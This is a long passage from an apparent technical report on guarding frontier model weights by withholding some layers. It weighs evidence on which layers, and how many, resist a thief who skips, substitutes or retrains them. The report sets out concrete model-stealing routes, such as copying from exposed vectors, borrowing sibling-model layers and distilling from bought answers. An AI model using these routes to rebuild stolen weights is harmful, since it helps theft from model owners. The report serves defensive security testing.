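Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 public worked solutions raised the scores of models with two or three missing layers, but they still scored below the intact model, and the gap widened as the thinking limit grew. Wang, Lyu and colleagues conclude that this kind of repair fails, but in one of their tests, Qwen3-8B without the two layers just below the top one solved 57% of the AIME24 problems after light fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. When the two removed layers were chosen by Block Influence instead, the best result was 20%. The 57% may be partly luck,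 because it is 17 problems out of 30 and the researchers picked the best of five learning rates using those same problems. The other learning rates gave between 20% and 47%.

Yuan and colleagues' Qwen3-32B held up well without a quarter of its layers, but it was larger than the 8-billion-parameter model that collapsed and had a much heavier repair. So the smaller model's collapse after a small repair doesn't show that a frontier model would collapse in the same way.

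The redundancy map also depends on the text used to make it. When Wang, Lyu and colleagues computed Block Influence for Qwen3-8B, the three most redundant layers were 20, 17 and 21 on books, but 2, 3 and 1 on competition maths. The choice of text made little difference for Llama-3.1-8B.

### How much protection the loss of reasoning gives

These results are mostly good news for the owner of a frontier model. Free models already answer exam questions well, so a stolen model is valuable mainly for tasks that free models can't do, such as long proofs and large programming jobs. If a partial copy loses those abilities first, it can be worse than a free model while its MMLU score is still high. An owner who judges partial copies by MMLU may therefore withhold more layers than necessary.

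But neither research group claims that recovery is impossible. Shrestha and colleagues deliberately studied what someone can do with little hardware and a moderate amount of data. Wang, Lyu and colleagues accept that large-scale retraining might restore the reasoning, though they think it would probably require the original training data.

Access to the intact model makes a large difference. With public answers, Llama's average retention on the four writing tests was 32.2%, about half of the 63.4% it reached with the intact model's answers. More than half of that difference came from summaries, where retention was 6.8% with public answers and 75.4% with the intact model's, but GSM8K retention was also lower with public answers, at 47% instead of 76%. Someone who stole part of an unreleased model would not have the intact model's answers. If the owner sells access to the model, someone holding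 a partial copy may be able to buy 90,000 answers fairly cheaply, unless the owner notices.

Knowledge survives even without such access. Llama kept 94% of its MMLU score when the repair used only public answers. The model's failure at maths therefore does little to reassure an owner who mainly fears that it knows something dangerous. The model may also still be able to retrieve information from a supplied text. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Llama-3.1-8B could still find a given item in a list almost perfectly unless it lost one of its first few layers. It also lost less accuracy on science questions when it had relevant facts to consult, which someone holding a partial copy can supply.

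A copy like this might be good enough to explain a hazardous procedure or sort through stolen documents, though none of these studies measured misuse. It would add to the danger only if it did these tasks better than a freely available model.

### Tests to run

An owner should use the following tests in the five-step procedure described earlier. The owner of a frontier model needs harder problems than these studies used, because the intact Qwen2.5-7B already scores 89% on GSM8K.

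1. A multiple-choice knowledge exam, scored so that guessing counts as zero.
2. The same exam with written answers.
3. One-step arithmetic, and word problems that take many steps.
4. Programming tasks marked by running the code, with a separate count of syntax errors, because code that runs can still be wrong.
5. Hard reasoning problems at several thinking limits and with repeated attempts. Thirty problems are too few.
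6. Summaries and searches of long documents, which a copy may still do well after it has lost its reasoning.
7. Private tests of whatever the owner most wants to keep from a thief, whether that is a commercial skill or dangerous knowledge.

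## Choosing which layers to withhold

After settling on the tests, the owner still has to decide which layers to withhold. Pruning research shows which layers someone with the stolen part can skip, and a smaller group of studies measures how hard it is to train replacements for missing layers. For most of the model, these two lines of research lead to different choices.

### Early experiments on image classifiers and game-playing agents

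The second kind of evidence starts with the 2018 study by Martic and colleagues. Their hardness measure, introduced earlier, divides the training needed to bring an incomplete model to some level of performance by the training the original run needed to reach that level. Suppose the original run took 10,000 steps to get halfway to its best performance and 100,000 steps to reach it. If the holder of the incomplete model needs 1,000 and 40,000 steps to reach the same levels, the hardness is 0.1 for half the performance and 0.4 for all of it.

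They retrained either the whole damaged network or only the part they had reset to random weights. Retraining the whole network was usually faster.

Recovering 50% or 80% of performance took far less training in ResNet50, which has residual connections, than in AlexNet, but full recovery took about 40% of the original training in both. This helps the owner of a frontier model, because such a model may be worth stealing only for its lead over free ones, and a partly recovered copy loses that lead.

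The number of missing weights hardly affected how hard they were to replace. A version of AlexNet with every layer 50% wider had roughly ten times as many weights as a version with every layer 50% narrower, but there was no significant difference in hardness. The type and location of the missing part mattered more. In A3C, an agent that plays Atari games, the lower layers were harder to replace than the upper ones, even though they had far fewer weights. A likely reason is that resetting a low layer makes the input to every later layer wrong. The effect was much smaller in AlexNet and in Rainbow, another Atari agent.

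Location mattered less in ResNet50. Martic and colleagues suggest this is because each layer adds to the features it receives instead of replacing them, which spreads simple and complex features across the whole network. The study tested convolutional image classifiers and game-playing agents, and is now mainly of historical interest. But transformers also have these residual connections, so its results suggest that location might matter little in them too.

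*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar ratio to language models, dividing the cost of producing an equivalent model by the cost of the original training. An attacker who fine-tuned a model assembled from pieces collected at different times needed at least 60% of the tokens required to train from scratch. However, that attacker had every piece, and the pieces didn't fit together because the training network kept changing them by design. The 60% therefore isn't an estimate of how much training it would take to replace missing pieces.

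### Hiding the first layers or the last

The SOLID study provides the most direct evidence on language models. Huang and colleagues recommend keeping the first few layers in protected hardware. Their attacker replaces the withheld layers with randomly initialized ones of the same architecture, then trains the model on about 51,000 examples.

They measure success by the distillation ratio, which is the replica's score divided by the intact model's score. The table gives the average ratio over 16 benchmarks covering common sense, reading, knowledge, code, maths and general ability. The attacker retrained all the weights.

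| Model | First layers hidden | Everything hidden | Only the last layer hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-70B | 21.9% (2 of 80 layers) | 22.8% | 77.9% |
| Llama2-7B | 25.3% (1 of 32) | 25.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5% (1 of 32) | 22.8% | 73.7% |
| Phi-2 | 23.9% (2 of 32) | 22.4% | 88.9% |

The paper's text gives the hidden share of Llama2-70B as 1.25%, but its results table gives 2.5%, which is correct for two layers out of 80.

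By this measure, hiding the first one or two layers protected the models about as well as hiding everything. The result was much the same when the attacker trained only the new layers in Llama2-70B, or trained them to reproduce the vectors leaving the protected hardware.

As in the pruning studies, guessing inflates these ratios. The replica of the fully hidden Llama2-70B scored at about guessing level on multiple-choice tests, with 23.0 on MMLU, and zero or almost zero on tests where the model must write its own answer. Guessing therefore accounts for nearly all of its 22.8% ratio, which also explains how hiding two layers can look slightly safer than hiding all 80. Counting 22.8% as zero and the intact model's score as 100% lowers the ratio for the replica with a retrained last layer from 78% to about 71%.

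Hiding the last two layers of Llama2-70B instead of the first two raised the average ratio to 74.9%. The replica matched the intact model on MMLU (63.6 against 63.1), but scored only about half as well on GSM8K's school-level maths problems (27.8 against 53.2) and HumanEval's programming tasks (13.4 against 25.0). Half of the attacker's training examples came from MMLU's training questions, which probably helped on that exam. An owner who cares about maths and code would get more protection from hiding the last layers than the average suggests, at least against an attack this small.

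Hiding the bottom layers instead of the top ones made little difference to legitimate customers. After a customer fine-tuned the exposed layers for maths, the model scored 62.4 with the first two layers hidden and 62.5 with the last two hidden.

### How recovery changes with depth

Huang and colleagues also varied the position of the hidden layers, hiding one layer at a time in Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B and two at a time in Phi-2. The table shows how much of the intact model's lead over a fully hidden model the attacker recovered, calculated from the average scores. Layers are numbered from 0, so the last is layer 31.

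| First hidden layer | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1% | 0% | 5% |
| 8 | −2% | 1% | 61% |
| 14 | 1% | 3% | 68% |
| 16 | 8% | 4% | 63% |
| 20 | 29% | 5% | 62% |
| 24 | 55% | 22% | 69% |
| 30 | 80% | 51% | 84% |

They call the point where recovery begins the transition layer, and place it at the fourteenth layer in Llama2-7B, the twenty-fourth in Mistral-7B and the first pair of layers in Phi-2. Hiding the layers before the transition therefore means hiding nearly half of Llama2-7B but almost none of Phi-2. In Llama2-7B, recovery then rises gradually over the remaining layers.

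Where the transition falls also depends on the test. With layer 16 of Llama2-7B hidden, the replica scored 43.2 on MMLU, against 45.8 for the intact model, but zero on the maths test GSM8K. With layer 24 hidden, it scored 0.8 on GSM8K, against 20.2 for the intact model. On TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without listing answers, it scored 15.7 against 57.2. Protection therefore ends around the middle of the model if measured by MMLU, but lasts until about layer 26 if measured by maths.

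### The transition-layer theorem

Huang and colleagues also support their rule with a theorem about a simplified transformer with infinitely many layers, each with an attention part but no feed-forward part. The weights are limited in size, and the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as is true of text. One layer is hidden, and the attacker has exact copies of all the others. The attacker replaces the hidden layer with one whose weights come from a continuous random distribution, which stands in for the result of imperfect training.

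Under these assumptions, there is a threshold α*, measured as a fraction of the way up the model. If the hidden layer is below α*, the replica's output almost surely collapses, meaning that all the token vectors become identical except possibly in length, which makes the tokens indistinguishable. If the hidden layer is above α*, then for at least one model and one input, the output doesn't collapse, whatever the replacement.

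The proof separates the part that all the tokens' vectors have in common from the differences between them. Each layer doubles the common part, but multiplies the differences by at most 1 + β, where β lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the permitted size of the weights. An imperfect replacement can introduce a common part, which every later layer then doubles. With enough layers still to come, it overwhelms the differences. This gives the threshold

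α* = log₂[ 2 / (1 + β) ]

If β is 0.5, the threshold is 0.415, or about layer 33 in an 80-layer model. If β is 0.9, the threshold is 0.074, or about layer 6. The transition in real models was found by experiment, not from this formula.

The theorem only weakly supports the rule, so the case for hiding early layers rests on the experiments. By the same arithmetic, an intact model of this kind also collapses unless the common part of its input is exactly zero, so a collapse doesn't show that a layer is missing. The theorem also predicts collapse for a replacement that differs from the true layer only in the tenth decimal place, but real models still work despite far larger rounding errors. Above the threshold, the theorem guarantees only that some output avoids collapse, which is much weaker than guaranteeing a working replica.

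### Predicting security without running the attack

Attacking every possible split takes a lot of training, so SOLID uses a shortcut called distillation difficulty:

DD(I) = average of L(θ₀(I))

Here I is the set of withheld layers, θ₀(I) is the model with random weights in those layers, before any training, and L is its next-token loss. Huang and colleagues average the loss over 1,500 examples and three random starts. They add layers to I from the bottom up until the average loss reaches 95% of its value when every layer is random. In Llama2-7B that value is 11.19, so the target is 10.63. Making only the first layer random gives 11.11, so the method stops after one layer.

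The justification is that a short training run barely changes the weights of a very large network, so the loss at the start should predict the loss at the end. In four models the score did track the attack results closely, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.98. It failed in OPT-350M, a much smaller model, where the correlation was only −0.33. The middle layers were the safest ones to hide in that model, but even there the replica kept 81% of the intact model's average score. (Guessing accounted for most of that, since hiding everything left 61%.)

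A longer attack breaks the assumption behind the score. In the *FlexiGPT* experiments described earlier, Llama-2-7B with full-strength copied layers had a loss of about 9.1 before training, high enough to look fairly safe on this scale, yet a billion tokens of training repaired nearly all the damage. Those copies included corrections taken from the missing weights, so the case isn't identical, but it shows that the starting loss can be a very poor measure of protection.

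SOLID's attacks were much shorter than that. They used 51,000 examples of up to 512 tokens each, or at most about 26 million tokens. The attacker had to train a Llama2-7B layer of about 200 million randomly initialized weights on these tokens.

Giving the attacker more data made little difference when the first layer of Llama2-7B was hidden. When the attack set grew from 51,000 to 500,000 examples, the average ratio rose only from 25.3% to 25.8%. With only the last layer hidden, it rose from 86.5% to 96.9%. The first-layer result is evidence that a somewhat larger attack of the same kind would also fail against a model with that layer hidden. But five passes over the largest set come to at most 1.3 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the two trillion in Llama2's original training.

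The small budget may also explain why location mattered so much more here than in ResNet50. Martic and colleagues retrained that network on all the original data, for as many steps as the original training. With a comparable budget, the difference between early and late layers in a language model might shrink too, and no result from SOLID rules that out.

### The same gap, filled or skipped

All the SOLID attacks start by replacing the missing layers with random ones. The study has no baseline in which the attacker skips the missing layers instead, although pruning research has found that many single layers can be skipped with little loss in performance.

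A model with one random layer starts from a much higher loss than a model with several layers missing. With one random layer anywhere in the first half of Llama2-7B, the loss before training is between 10.3 and 11.3. Guessing uniformly among Llama2's 32,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.4, so the model predicts text about as badly as if it knew nothing. Men and colleagues tested a lower-precision version of the same model, and its loss was only about 3.7 with nine layers removed. They used different text, but that can't account for a gap this wide.

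Skipping a hidden layer may even work better than SOLID's attack does after the replica is trained. With layer 24 of Llama2-7B hidden, the trained replica kept 69% of the intact model's average score. Men and colleagues deleted that layer and eight others around it without retraining, and the model kept 86%. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the tests differ and SOLID used the chat version of the model. Still, an attacker who lacked only layer 24 would probably have done better to skip it.

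The likely explanation is that the two methods measure different things. This is an inference, since neither group tested both on the same model.

- A random layer adds noise, which passes through every later layer. The result mostly reflects how much disruption the noise causes at that depth, and whether a short training run can remove it. An early or middle position has many layers after it, so the disruption is severe.
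- Skipping adds no noise. The result reflects how much the missing layer contributed and whether later layers can manage without it. A typical middle layer contributes a small adjustment, so the model loses little.

Hiding a single middle layer can therefore look as safe in SOLID's test as hiding the whole model, yet give almost no protection. This is probably true of layers 8 to 14 of Llama2-7B. The attacker recovered nothing when one of them was missing, but Men and colleagues found that deleting many of the model's middle layers one at a time made little difference.

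The first layers are different because they do well on both tests. Men et al. and Su et al. both found that these layers are usually among the most damaging to skip.

An owner can fix this flaw in the SOLID test by replacing the withheld layers with new ones whose output matrices start at zero, so that the attack starts from a model that behaves as if those layers were skipped. Running the attack from that starting point, from a copy of a neighbouring layer and from random weights would show which helps the holder of the stolen part most. If the attack does well from the zeroed matrices, the layer is a poor choice to withhold, however badly the attack does from random weights.

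### Weak points of hiding the first layers

Withholding the first layers has a weakness that depends on how the owner deploys the model. In SOLID, the attacker chooses the text that goes into the protected hardware and sees the vectors that come out. The attacker then only has to copy a network of one or two layers with known inputs and outputs. With Llama2-70B, each token gives the attacker 8,192 numbers to match, which is much more information than a single next word.

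The attack that used these vectors still failed, but it made 30 passes over the same 51,000 examples, and an attacker with unlimited queries could collect thousands of times as many. This is probably the most promising attack on a model with hidden early layers, so an owner who exposes the vectors should test it with far more examples. Someone who had only stolen the later layers from a data centre wouldn't have the vectors.

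A small open model from the same family might also provide a substitute for the withheld layers. Csordás and colleagues used a linear map to predict one Qwen model's residual stream from a smaller sibling's. A holder of the stolen layers could try running the sibling's first layers and passing their output through a similar map, training the map and the stolen layers together. The SOLID attacks didn't include this approach, and it may not work, but it would start from layers that already process text.

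Some models also depart from the usual pattern. The early layers of Qwen3-32B matter less than its late ones. An owner who trains with CheckFree+, the method for surviving machine failures, prepares the second stage to replace the first.

### Hiding only the last layer

Unlike a middle layer, the last layer is hard to skip but easy to retrain. Deleting it nearly doubled the perplexity of Llama2-7B. Retraining it is easy because someone who holds all the earlier layers already has its correct input, and the training signal from each next token reaches it without passing through any other transformer layer.

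On Llama2-70B, the attacker who retrained the last layer reached 99% of the intact model's score on PIQA, 97% on MMLU and 80% on GSM8K, but only 59% on programming and 40% on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall. These figures come from the small attack set, and the Llama2-7B results suggest that more data would raise them.

Withholding the output matrix that follows the last layer is even less reliable. Huang and colleagues note that two studies from 2024, one of them on a production model, suggest that an attacker can recover final-layer weights from the model's output scores alone.

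Hiding the last layer could still be useful against a holder who can't do any training, though it protects search much less than writing.

### When a public model supplies the missing layers

The position of the withheld layers may hardly matter if the owner built the model by fine-tuning a public one. In *TEESlice*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed schemes that keep part of a network in protected hardware and chose one of each of five types: those that hide deep layers, shallow layers, intermediate layers, the largest weights, or the non-linear parts. In their setting, the attacker could download public pre-trained models and query the victim model a limited number of times.

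None of the schemes gave much protection. The attacker's stolen copies were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as copies made with the whole network hidden, compared with 4.57 times when nothing was hidden. Changing how much each scheme hid didn't solve the problem, because the best setting varied with the model and the data.

According to Li and colleagues, the problem is that the owner fine-tunes the whole public model on private data before choosing what to hide. By then, the private changes are spread through all the weights. The attacker has most of those changes in the exposed part and can replace the missing layers with the public model's, which are probably similar. The networks in this comparison were mostly older designs and not language models, but the argument applies to any model fine-tuned from a public one.

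In the SOLID study, Huang and colleagues attacked the chat versions of Llama2 models, whose base versions Meta has published. An attacker could have taken the first two layers from the base model, but the experiments used random ones. For the developer of a frontier model trained from scratch, the equivalent danger is an earlier version of the same model that has leaked or that the developer has released.

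### Comparing the positions

The table combines the two kinds of evidence for a model with no public ancestor. The retraining column applies only to attacks of the size tested in SOLID.

| Position | If the holder skips it | If the holder retrains it from random weights | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First few layers | Usually does severe damage | Failed in every larger model tested | Su and colleagues; Men and colleagues; Huang and colleagues |
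| Middle layers | One layer often costs little on exams, more on maths | Failed in Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B; largely worked in Phi-2 | Men and colleagues; Shrestha and colleagues; Huang and colleagues |
| Deep layers below the last | Least damage in most models, especially after healing | Worked better towards the top, with maths and code lagging behind | Gromov and colleagues; Huang and colleagues |
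| Last layer | Clear loss in text prediction | Recovered 74–89% of the average score | Men and colleagues; Huang and colleagues |

The first few layers are the best place to start, because withholding them was the only choice that protected against both skipping and retraining. The evidence is still limited, since the largest model tested in SOLID dates from 2023 and none of the paper's attacks used more than a tiny fraction of the original training budget.

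An owner who can withhold more layers should next look for the ones that the most valuable skills depend on. These can be in unexpected places, such as the sensitive middle layers of Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. To find them, the owner can delete each layer in turn and run the maths, code or private tests instead of MMLU. The layers whose deletion lowers the scores most are candidates, but the owner still has to attack the full set after choosing it, because a holder may be able to restore the skill with training.

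It isn't clear whether these extra layers should be next to the first ones or scattered through the model. Su and colleagues' results after repair suggest that scattered gaps would hurt a holder more than a single contiguous gap would. But scattered gaps leave intact neighbours on both sides of each missing layer, which CheckFree needs to rebuild a lost stage. An owner with a fixed number of layers to withhold should attack both arrangements and choose the one where the repaired model scores lower.

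## Deciding how many layers to withhold

In offsite-tuning, a customer fine-tunes a reduced copy of a model. The method depends on that copy being worse than the full model, so it is a natural place to look for a safe number of layers to withhold.

### Offsite-tuning

*Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) presents a method for customers, such as hospitals, that want to adapt a proprietary model to private data without sending the data to the model's owner. The owner sends the customer the first two layers, the last two, and a thinned version of everything in between. The customer fine-tunes the four outer layers while the thinned middle stays frozen, then returns those four to the owner, who plugs them into the full model.

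Xiao and colleagues set three conditions for the result:

1. The full model with the tuned layers plugged in must beat the untuned full model. Otherwise the tuning was pointless.
2. It must also beat the tuned thinned model. Otherwise the customer would simply keep using that one.
3. It must come close to a full model that someone fine-tuned directly. Otherwise the customer gives up too much quality for privacy.

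Only the second condition protects the owner.

To thin m middle layers down to k, the owner numbers them from 0 and keeps layer ⌊j · (m − 1)/(k − 1)⌋ for each j from 0 to k − 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. GPT2-XL has 48 layers, of which four are outer layers and 44 are middle layers. Keeping 16 of the 44 gives a step of 2.87, so the owner keeps middle layers 0, 2, 5, 8 and so on up to 43. The customer gets these 16 and the four outer layers, 20 in all. The other 28 are missing, in 15 gaps of one or two layers each.

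The owner then trains the 16 kept layers to do the work of the original 44, a step known as distillation. The training minimises

average of ‖E*(x) − E(x)‖²

where x is a vector entering the middle of the model, E(x) is what the 44 layers turn it into, and E*(x) is what the 16 layers turn it into. Xiao and colleagues ran this once over a thirtieth of the Pile, a large public text collection. In effect, the owner heals the thinned model before handing it over, with the intact model as teacher.

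| Test | Full model, untuned | Thinned model, tuned | Full model with tuned layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | 40.0% | 35.8% | 41.6% |
| SciQ | 83.2% | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 33.0% | 39.4% | 39.9% |
| WikiText perplexity | 20.44 | 17.64 | 14.94 |

### Whether such a gap protects anything

With 58% of its layers missing, the tuned thinned model keeps 99% of the full model's advantage over random guessing on SciQ, but only 65% on HellaSwag. Using the owner's full model would give a customer just five more correct answers per thousand on SciQ, so a customer who only needs to answer science questions already has nearly everything they wanted. The tuned thinned model also beat the untuned full model on five of the nine language tests.

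The gap was even smaller in image models. A thinned version of EVA, a vision transformer, scored 99.52% on a standard set of small photographs, compared with 99.63% for the full model with the tuned layers. Xiao and colleagues suggest that large and small vision models hardly differ on such datasets. Whether a thinned model meets the second condition therefore depends heavily on how hard the test is.

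These scores are also for an honest customer, who trains four layers and leaves the rest frozen. A thief could train all 20 layers, add new ones in the gaps, and use far more text, so 35.8% on HellaSwag is the least a determined thief could expect. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the method leaks nothing, and leave attempts to reconstruct the full model to future work. *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) builds on their method and accepts that a thinned model gives away information about the original. It suggests that poor performance might mean a lower risk of reverse engineering, but this hasn't been tested.

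Offsite-tuning also requires the owner to distill the thinned model so that it behaves enough like the original for the customer's training to transfer. Without distillation, the thinned GPT2-XL had a perplexity of 30.48 after tuning, and the full model with the tuned layers had 19.69, barely better than the 20.44 it had before tuning. Distillation improved these to 17.64 and 14.94, but it cut the difference in loss between the two models from 0.44 to 0.17. An owner who only wants secrecy should avoid distillation, because it improves the model they expose.

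### Setting the gap by layer importance

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *ScaleOT*, choose the missing layers more carefully. They give every layer an importance score and a small stand-in network called a harmonizer. They then repeatedly build trial models in which harmonizers replace half of the layers, with low-scoring layers more likely to be replaced. Some rounds train the harmonizers to predict text. Others compare three trial models on held-out text, using the reward

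r(j) = e^(−L(j)) − average of e^(−L)

Here L(j) is the loss of trial model j, and the average is over the three models. The layers a trial model kept gain importance if it does better than average and lose importance if it does worse.

The owner then chooses what share of the layers to replace with harmonizers, normally a quarter, and how strongly to simplify the attention weights in the remaining middle layers. The simplification approximates each weight matrix with one of lower rank. The table shows GPT2-XL's average scores on eight question-answering tests. The untuned full model averaged 41.9.

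| Method | Thinned model, tuned | Full model with tuned layers | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offsite-tuning | 45.4 | 48.3 | 2.9 |
| ScaleOT, replacing layers only | 48.5 | 50.1 | 1.6 |
| ScaleOT, also simplifying attention | 45.0 | 49.3 | 4.3 |

Choosing dispensable layers to withhold improved the thinned model and narrowed the gap. The gap widened again only when Yao and colleagues damaged the attention weights they handed over. An owner concerned with secrecy should instead withhold the layers with the highest importance scores. These scores differed considerably between OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-7B, two older open models, but the first layer scored high in both, which agrees with the case for withholding the bottom layers.

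A year later, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, dropped no layers at all and compressed the weights inside them. They wrote the aim of offsite-tuning as a single quantity to minimise:

[L(plug-in) − L(fully tuned)] − λ · [L(thinned) − L(plug-in)]

L is the loss on the customer's task, and λ is the weight the owner gives to secrecy relative to quality. (The paper first prints the second bracket with the wrong sign, which would reward a good thinned model, but its later equations have the intended sign.) On OPT-1.3B, the average gap was 4.8 points, compared with 3.7 for ScaleOT and 2.4 for the original method. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters.

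*FedProxy* (2026) found that methods of this kind consistently perform worse than ordinary fine-tuning with the model and data in one place. This shortfall is a problem for the third condition, which matters to customers. As evidence of secrecy, all these studies rely on a gap of a few points between two scores, measured without anyone trying to steal the model. They don't establish how many layers an owner could safely withhold.

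### An 80-layer model in ten stages

Suppose an 80-layer model is split into ten stages of eight layers, from stage 1 (layers 1–8) to stage 10 (layers 73–80). Published tests on Llama-2-70B, which also has 80 layers, partly show how many layers to withhold. The table covers two positions for the gap left by the withheld layers. One gap ends at layer 72, which leaves the holder the special last layer, and the other begins at layer 1.

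| Stages missing | Deep gap, after light healing | Gap from the first layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One (10%) | Layers 65–72. MMLU nearly intact, maths already worse | Layers 1–8. No test at this size |
| Three (30%) | Layers 49–72. MMLU still fairly flat, maths worse | Layers 1–24. No test at this size |
| Five (50%) | Layers 33–72. MMLU at or near chance | Layers 1–40. No test at this size |

The deep column comes from experiments by Gromov and colleagues. When they removed the deepest layers, the gaps ran up to layer 79, seven layers higher than in this example. But the exact position of the gap seems to have mattered little after healing.

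Withholding one deep stage gives little protection when measured by exam performance. It somewhat reduces the model's maths ability, but someone holding the stolen layers could probably recover part of that with a larger budget.

Withholding three deep stages still leaves the holder well short of the point where MMLU scores collapse. Llama-2 models healed on web text kept their MMLU scores with well over 30% of their layers missing. Sun, Pickett and colleagues got a different result with narrower training. They skipped middle layers of Llama2-7B, then fine-tuned the whole shortened model for one pass over the training questions of ARC, a set of science exam questions. The fine-tuning helped when less than 30% of the layers were missing and did harm when more were. This shows a risk of narrow fine-tuning, but it isn't good evidence of a limit on what a holder can repair.

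Gromov and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B's performance collapses when 40% to 50% of its layers, or 32 to 40, are missing. Withholding five stages removes 40 layers, so a holder with one graphics processor would probably be left with a model that scores at chance on MMLU. A richer holder might do much better, as Minitron did after losing half its layers, though its retraining relied on the intact model.

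None of these studies removed the whole first stage of a model this large, so the owner must rely on smaller experiments, in which skipping early layers usually did severe damage. The SOLID attack on Llama2-70B gives some evidence about retraining, since it failed with only the first two layers missing. An attacker who lacks eight layers can't do better with the same data and computing power, because an attacker who lacks two could always discard six more. Withholding stage 1 should therefore be at least as safe as SOLID's split, though neither has been tested against a long retraining run.

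A test on a newer model makes it less clear where the first stage should end. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) skipped every run of consecutive layers in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, without healing, and measured its accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy collapsed when the run included layers from both sides of layer 6. Skipping layers past layer 25 made roughly no difference. The first tenth of a 36-layer model is fewer than four layers, so the equivalent of stage 1 would end before the boundary at layer 6, which would fall within stage 2.

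The boundary may fall at a different relative depth in a larger model. Sun, Pickett and colleagues found that the distinctive early layers make up a smaller share of larger models in the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The owner of an 80-layer model should test withholding stage 1, stage 2, and both together.

If withholding stage 1 alone isn't enough, withholding the bottom three or five stages leaves the holder far more to rebuild. In a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, each layer has a little under 0.9 billion weights, so one stage (8 layers) has about 7 billion, three stages (24 layers) have about 21 billion, and five stages (40 layers) have about 35 billion. These counts indicate the scale of the job, but no published result translates them into a cost.

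### One long gap or several short ones

An owner who can withhold three stages might withhold stages 7, 8 and 9, which leaves one gap of 24 layers, or stages 3, 6 and 9, which leaves three gaps of eight layers each. Both choices remove 24 layers, but the holder would have to repair the model differently.

Gromov and colleagues expected several gaps to harm the model more than one, since each gap creates another mismatch between a layer and its new input. Lu and colleagues similarly argue that removing scattered layers disrupts the flow of features through the model. The evidence for this is weak, because random removal usually takes out some of the early layers too.

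The evidence from Offsite-Tuning has the same problem. Uniform thinning removed 10 of OPT-6.7B's 32 layers, taking single layers spaced through the model, and its HellaSwag score fell from 50.5% to 28.3%, close to guessing. That drop is severe for removing 31% of the layers, but the removed layers included the fifth, which may explain part of the drop.

Pruning methods that can remove layers from anywhere mostly remove one consecutive run, as Block Influence did in the Llama2 and Baichuan2 models. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) lists similar choices by another method, Shortened LLaMA. Of the 40 layers in Llama-2-13B, it removed eight, layers 30–37 (counting from 0). Of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B, each method removed six: Block Influence removed 23–28, and Shortened LLaMA removed 23–26, 28 and 29. Because dispensable layers are evidently close together, pruning research has produced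 much more data on single deep gaps than on scattered ones, so owners who scatter their withheld layers have less evidence to guide them.

Other results suggest that the holder is better off with scattered gaps than with one block missing. Su and colleagues found that scattered gaps did less harm, though only before repair. The ScaleOT study spread its harmonizers across four sections of the model because replacing many adjacent layers at once risked making training collapse. Small substitutes like these may work better with genuine layers between them.

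What the holder can observe probably matters as much. If they can see the true vectors on both sides of each gap, then three gaps of eight layers are three separate copying jobs, each with known inputs and outputs. With one gap of 24 layers, they see only what enters the first missing layer and what leaves the last, and must copy all 24 as a unit. An owner who expects the holder to see those vectors therefore has some reason to prefer one long gap. If a thief is likely to have only the files, there is some reason to scatter the missing layers instead. These are inferences, so the owner should test both arrangements by attacking them.

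Scattered gaps also need to be far apart. If an owner withholds layers 30 and 32, the holder can discard layer 31 and face a single gap of three layers. If the owner withholds stages 3, 6 and 9, the holder would have to discard stages 4, 5, 7 and 8 to join the gaps, which would leave only 24 of the 80 layers.

### When to stop adding layers

The rule is to enlarge the withheld set until skipping, substitution and every affordable amount of healing all leave the model below the chosen bar, on the chosen tasks. In practice:

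1. Write down the tasks, the score of the best freely available model on each, and the largest training budget a holder might spend.
2. Put the layers in the order in which to withhold them, starting with the first few and then adding those that the most valuable skills depend on.
3. Withhold the first group and run every attack, including attacks that use the intact model's answers or vectors if the holder could get them.
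4. If any attack beats the bar on a task that matters, add the next group and repeat.

The holder can also drop some of the exposed layers to make a smoother join, or run some of them twice. Westerhoff and colleagues found that repeating layers 18–22 made the intact Qwen3-8B slightly more accurate without any training. A test that keeps every exposed layer in its original place can therefore underestimate what the holder can do.

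In an invented example, the intact model scores 70 on a private programming test, and the best free model scores 50. The holder could train on up to 100 billion tokens, but the owner wants to test only up to 10 billion.

| Withheld | Skipped | Best untrained substitute | Healed, 0.1 billion tokens | Healed, 1 billion | Healed, 10 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers 1–2 | 3 | 11 | 38 | 47 | 56 |
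| Layers 1–8 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 27 | 34 |

An owner who stopped testing at a billion training tokens would have accepted the first split, which fails at 10 billion. With the second split, the score rises by 7 points for each tenfold increase in training, so it would reach about 41 at 100 billion tokens, which is below the bar with some room for error. The owner should want a margin of at least 5 points, which is twice the standard error of a score near 50% on a 400-question test. The extrapolation is also only a guess, because scores can level off or jump, just as MMLU scores suddenly fall when one more layer is removed.

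The owner can judge how much healing they can afford by comparing it with the original training. For Llama-2, healing on 10 billion tokens takes at most about 0.5% of the original training compute, and 100 billion takes about 5%, not counting runs to try different settings. For many frontier models, the owner can run the larger tests only on a smaller model of the same design, and should leave a wider margin if they do.

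The owner doesn't have to test every stage. An attacker missing fewer layers can always discard some and imitate one missing more, so the best possible attack never gets stronger as the withheld set grows. With ten stages in a fixed order, the owner can test withholding five first, then try a smaller or larger set depending on the result. This finds, in at most four rounds, the smallest set that protects the model well enough. If the attack's measured score rises when the owner withholds more, the attack on the smaller set was too weak and the owner should repeat it.

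### Why a percentage doesn't carry over

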